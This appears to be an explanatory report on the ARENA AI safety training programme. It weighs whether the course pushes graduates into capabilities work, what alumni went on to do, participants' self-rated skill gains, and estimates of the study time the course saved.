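In September 2023, a reader who had skimmed ARENA's report on its second run commented that the organisers seemed to have "successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". The reader gave no reasons, but the worry is easy to understand, because the skills are general enough to be useful in capabilities research too.

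McDougall almost certainly wrote ARENA's reply. He thought the point was valuable and admitted that the report should have discussed it. He said the organisers had strongly favoured applicants who already knew about alignment, had advertised where such people would see it, and had encouraged participants to mix with the alignment researchers in the same office. Every participant had chosen a capstone project related to alignment, although the organisers did not strictly require it, and nearly half were still working on theirs. In the exit survey, participants' median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%.

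A commenter, perhaps the same critic, refined the objection by arguing that alignment jobs are fewer, less stable and less well paid, so people who would rather do alignment may end up applying for capabilities jobs. The commenter added that what graduates do in their first year is a poor guide to what they will be doing two or three years later. But the commenter had met some of ARENA's participants and thought the organisers were choosing them well.

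McDougall replied with the record of the first run, which was by then about a year old. He said all five full-time participants had gone on to do things he was excited about. Between them, they had

- interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley
- worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, including on some recent papers
- built a community around open-source tools for interpretability
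- taken a job in interpretability at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group
- joined SERI MATS
- done a work trial at the start-up Leap Labs
- received funding for independent research on eliciting latent knowledge.

Some of the five had done more than one of these things, and McDougall did not say who had done what. Only the EleutherAI job is clearly long-term employment, so the list is good evidence that the five stayed in the field for a year but weaker evidence that they found careers in it. McDougall guessed that at least a few graduates of such courses do work on capabilities, but thought the others easily outweighed them. He said he would change his mind if, after another year, a nontrivial fraction of graduates were working on capabilities, which he predicted would not happen.

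A graduate of ARENA 2.0 wrote that there was "a good chance I work in capabilities next year". The graduate would mostly have preferred to work in alignment and was applying to several labs, but had spent several months with partial funding or none. If that continued, the graduate thought a capabilities job would be better than trading or work outside machine learning. The graduate did not blame the course, and thought that training competent technical researchers unavoidably gives them the skills for capabilities work.

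This is only one person, and the thread does not record what they did next. But it is the best evidence for the objection, because ARENA had selected someone who wanted to do alignment research. Even when the organisers choose people for their motives, they can't fund them for years afterwards.

Selective admission is still the organisers' best answer to the critic, but it makes the course's own effect harder to measure. If ARENA mostly admits people who would have worked on alignment anyway, few of them will go into capabilities, but the course will have changed few careers.

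### What graduates went on to do

Redwood Research published the clearest early results. By the time it advertised the second MLAB in 2022, it had hired three of the first course's 28 participants and three of its teaching assistants. A fourth participant had turned down an offer for a job elsewhere in effective altruism. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so Redwood probably made offers to four of the nine or ten who could. That rate is high, but Redwood had watched them all program for three weeks, and the course may have helped them partly by serving as a long job trial.

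No exit survey or list of later jobs seems to be public for WMLB, and no participant seems to have published an account of what the course led to. Open Philanthropy's description of its grants covers only what the money was for, and the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment wrote their announcement before the course took place. The closest evidence of an outcome is the question from the WMLB graduate who wanted to join ARENA 2.0. That person was still trying to build up skills for the field a few months later, but it is unclear whether they took the second course.

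There is more evidence about the January 2023 camp in Cambridge, England, but none of it applies to WMLB. Nearly everyone who gave feedback preferred the camp to their alternatives, and according to hannah, 82% found it better than they had expected. She also reported that teams of participants and teaching assistants won first and second place that month in a mechanistic interpretability hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. This is better evidence of skill than a satisfaction survey, although the assistants already knew the material. Chris Mathwin, a member of the second-placed team, said he had kept working with some of the people he met. Richard Ren said the camp had prepared him for graduate deep learning classes, and that talking to an economist there had changed his view of policy careers.

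Within three months of the end of ARENA 2.0, OpenAI had hired one participant for its DC Evals team ("DC" probably stands for "dangerous capabilities"), and another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Several others had done a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. The rest were returning to their degrees, continuing their capstone projects, or applying for grants and jobs. Of the 16 people who answered ARENA's exit survey, 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and 13 strongly agreed that they had made valuable connections. Only five strongly agreed that they were more confident that they were a good fit for alignment, and another seven agreed. Some had become more interested in governance, which surprised the organisers.

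Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic also contacted ARENA straight after the course to ask about promising participants. O'Rourke and McDougall took this as a sign that they were teaching the right skills. The critic could have drawn the opposite conclusion, since both companies build more powerful models as well as doing safety research.

The organisers planned to contact the participants again after about six months to find out whether ARENA had helped them get their jobs. The results do not seem to be public, and none of the reports on the sixth, seventh and eighth runs includes a follow-up of earlier participants. In its call for the seventh run, ARENA mentioned alumni who had joined research programmes such as MATS and LASR Labs, become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, or started their own organisations. It did not say how many, and at least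 120 people had taken part in the first six runs, so the alumni it mentioned could be most of the participants or a small minority. Since the fifth run, ARENA has introduced new participants to alumni working in AI safety, so it is in touch with some of them.

The recent reports do contain numbers, which the organisers collected on the last day of each course:

| Run | Applications | Finished | Confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety | What participants credited to the course |
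|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | About 280 | 27 | 4, including continuing jobs | 1 part-time job, at least 2 hiring processes |
| 7.0 | About 370 | 29 | None reported | 1 hiring process |
| 8.0 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 2 hiring processes |

ARENA acknowledges that all six participants with jobs at the end of the eighth run had secured them before the course began. The course therefore did not get them hired, though it may have prepared them to do the jobs better. Two more participants were in hiring processes that they credited to the course. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had yet led to a job. Another four were in hiring processes that they did not credit to the course, eight were applying for jobs, and five planned to apply. The last participant was going into work that involves both AI safety and biosecurity.

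(ARENA gives two figures for how many people it accepted for this run. It mentions 30 offers in one place and 35 selected participants in another, eight of whom could not attend. The second figure fits the 27 who started, one of whom left partway through.)

Across the three runs, 82 people credited the course with one part-time job and at least five hiring processes. A count taken on the last day is bound to be low, because few people have had time to apply for anything. The case for ARENA's effect on careers therefore depends on what happened in the following months, which ARENA has not reported. When the seventh run ended, 14 people were actively applying for jobs in what ARENA called a highly competitive market. The graduate of ARENA 2.0 had described the same situation. If there are more good applicants than jobs, a graduate who gets one may be displacing someone nearly as good.

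### What participants thought they had learned

In the eighth run, participants rated their skills out of 10 before and after the course. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. Their confidence in specific tasks generally rose more, for example from 3.3 to 7.9 for building a deep Q-network and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent with PPO. The task ratings are probably more reliable, because someone who has just written a deep Q-network has a fair idea of whether they could write another.

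These are still self-assessments. After ARENA 2.0, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to add other measures, such as judging capstone projects on originality, depth of understanding and code quality. The later reports still rely almost entirely on surveys.

People who know little about a subject may overrate themselves because they don't realise how much there is to know. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start, which would make their progress look smaller than it was. For the next two runs, the organisers asked participants to look back at their first answers. In the seventh, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In the eighth, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves.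 Because the errors go in both directions, the organisers cannot correct for them by adding a point or two.

People also judge themselves by different standards. The eighth group came from ARENA's most competitive round of applications and had more doctoral students and PhD holders than any before it, yet its members initially rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations than the seventh group had. ARENA thought this was probably because academics from other fields were especially aware of how much they still had to learn. That is plausible, and it would mean that one person's rating of 3 may represent as much knowledge as another's 4. Five weeks in an office full of researchers could also change a person's standards.

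The surveys give some evidence that the course affects what people want to do. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4 in the sixth run, from 8.3 to 8.7 in the seventh and from 7.4 to 8.7 in the eighth. Eighteen of the 26 people in the eighth run said their career goals had changed at least partly, and four said they had changed significantly. Most arrived leaning towards AI safety, so the course probably strengthened more decisions than it reversed.

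### How many weeks the course saved

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's material equally well on their own. In the eighth run, their answers totalled 9.6 weeks on average. The course lasted five weeks, so a simple estimate of the time saved is 4.6 weeks per person, or about 120 weeks for all 26 participants.

That calculation is slightly unfair to ARENA. The 9.6 weeks cover only the four weeks of teaching, because nobody estimated how long the capstone week would have taken alone. The like-for-like saving is 9.6 − 4 = 5.6 weeks each, or about 146 weeks in total. The same method gives these results for the last three runs:

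| Estimated weeks of self-study | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Saving per person over four weeks | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Saving for the whole group | 184 | 157 | 146 |

The totals are a little too high, since a few people in each run skipped the optional first week. The time spent by applicants and staff also has to be subtracted. For the seventh run, ARENA told applicants to spend no more than 90 minutes on the form. If the same limit applied to the eighth, its 571 applicants, almost all of whom did not get a place, spent up to 857 hours on forms, or about 21 working weeks. Six people organized or taught the eighth run, which would be up to 30 weeks of work during the course. Subtracting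 both leaves about 95 weeks, without counting coding tests, interviews or the time spent writing exercises.

The bigger uncertainty is in the estimates themselves, which, like the feedback from the Cambridge camp, depend on people guessing about something that never happened. The estimate for interpretability fell by almost a week between the seventh and eighth runs, although McDougall had added new exercises. Perhaps participants who had got only halfway through the material were imagining a shorter course of study. The estimate for fundamentals rose by a week over the same period, probably because the participants had different backgrounds. A one-week change in the average changes the group's total by 26 weeks, so the answer depends heavily on who takes part.

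Many people also use the exercises without attending the course. By September 2023, more than 300 people had joined ARENA's online group for studying the material. Six of the 15 people in Neel Nanda's group at SERI MATS ranked the material among the three resources that had helped them most. The free notebooks therefore already provide some of ARENA's value, and the London course is worth its cost only if it adds enough to them.

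### Whether they would have got there anyway

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and teaching assistant, argues that ARENA's biggest benefit to the field is that a place on the course helps other programmes identify good candidates. Part of the evidence is that at least four graduates of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, went on to selective fellowships: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one at Anthropic. The author suspects that all four had a very good chance of getting in without ARBOx, because these programmes look for similar people. If ARBOx did help them a lot, the purpose of ARENA's three extra weeks is unclear.

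James Hindmarch, replying for ARENA, thought the four fellowships could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. A member of ARBOx's staff suggested that a short course might do so much because people may gain most of their confidence, motivation and sense of direction in the first two weeks. Surveys and private conversations had indicated that these seemed to account for a large part of the course's value. Participants agreed strongly that ARBOx had developed their technical skills, but much less strongly that it was valuable as a signal. The staff member warned that such answers can mislead, and said ARBOx was following up with its graduates after six months.

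Comparing participants with similar people who did not attend would help settle this. Hindmarch said ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants it did not select, and found that attending had an effect for people on the margin. This is the most relevant evidence in the dispute, because applicants just above and just below the selection cutoff should be about equally able and committed. But ARENA has not published the comparison, and Hindmarch did not say how large the effect was or which outcomes he had counted. He also conceded that signalling could explain it. Whether ARENA taught participants something or only improved their CVs matters much more to a funder than to a participant who gets a fellowship, since a better CV may only move a place from one good candidate to another.

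ARENA could also fairly easily compare participants with people it selected who were unable to attend. There were eight such people for the eighth run and nine for the seventh. They had passed the same tests as the participants, so their later careers would be a rough guide to what happens without the course. But the groups are small, and people sometimes drop out for reasons that affect their careers. For example, one person selected for the sixth run gave up the place to take a job.

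The best defence of ARENA is that many participants would not have done the work alone at all. One participant in the eighth run said the main benefit to their learning was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than that it made the learning faster. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. Hindmarch has found that people generally struggle to get through it independently. Even the proposal agrees that participants work much harder at ARENA than they otherwise would, and objects only that research sprints would be a better use of the effort.

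If this is right, many participants would never have put in the 9.6 weeks without the course. Everything they learned would then be due to the course, and subtracting five weeks from 9.6 would give too low an estimate of the time saved. The estimate may be too high for the six people who arrived with jobs in AI safety, since they would soon have been learning at work with colleagues' help. ARENA's averages combine both kinds of participant, so they can't show which kind is more common.

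McDougall gave his own move into alignment after the second MLAB as an example of how a course can motivate people, since he made the move before he was ready to apply for full-time positions. But he was interested in training alignment engineers before he took the course, so MLAB probably sped up a change he was already considering.
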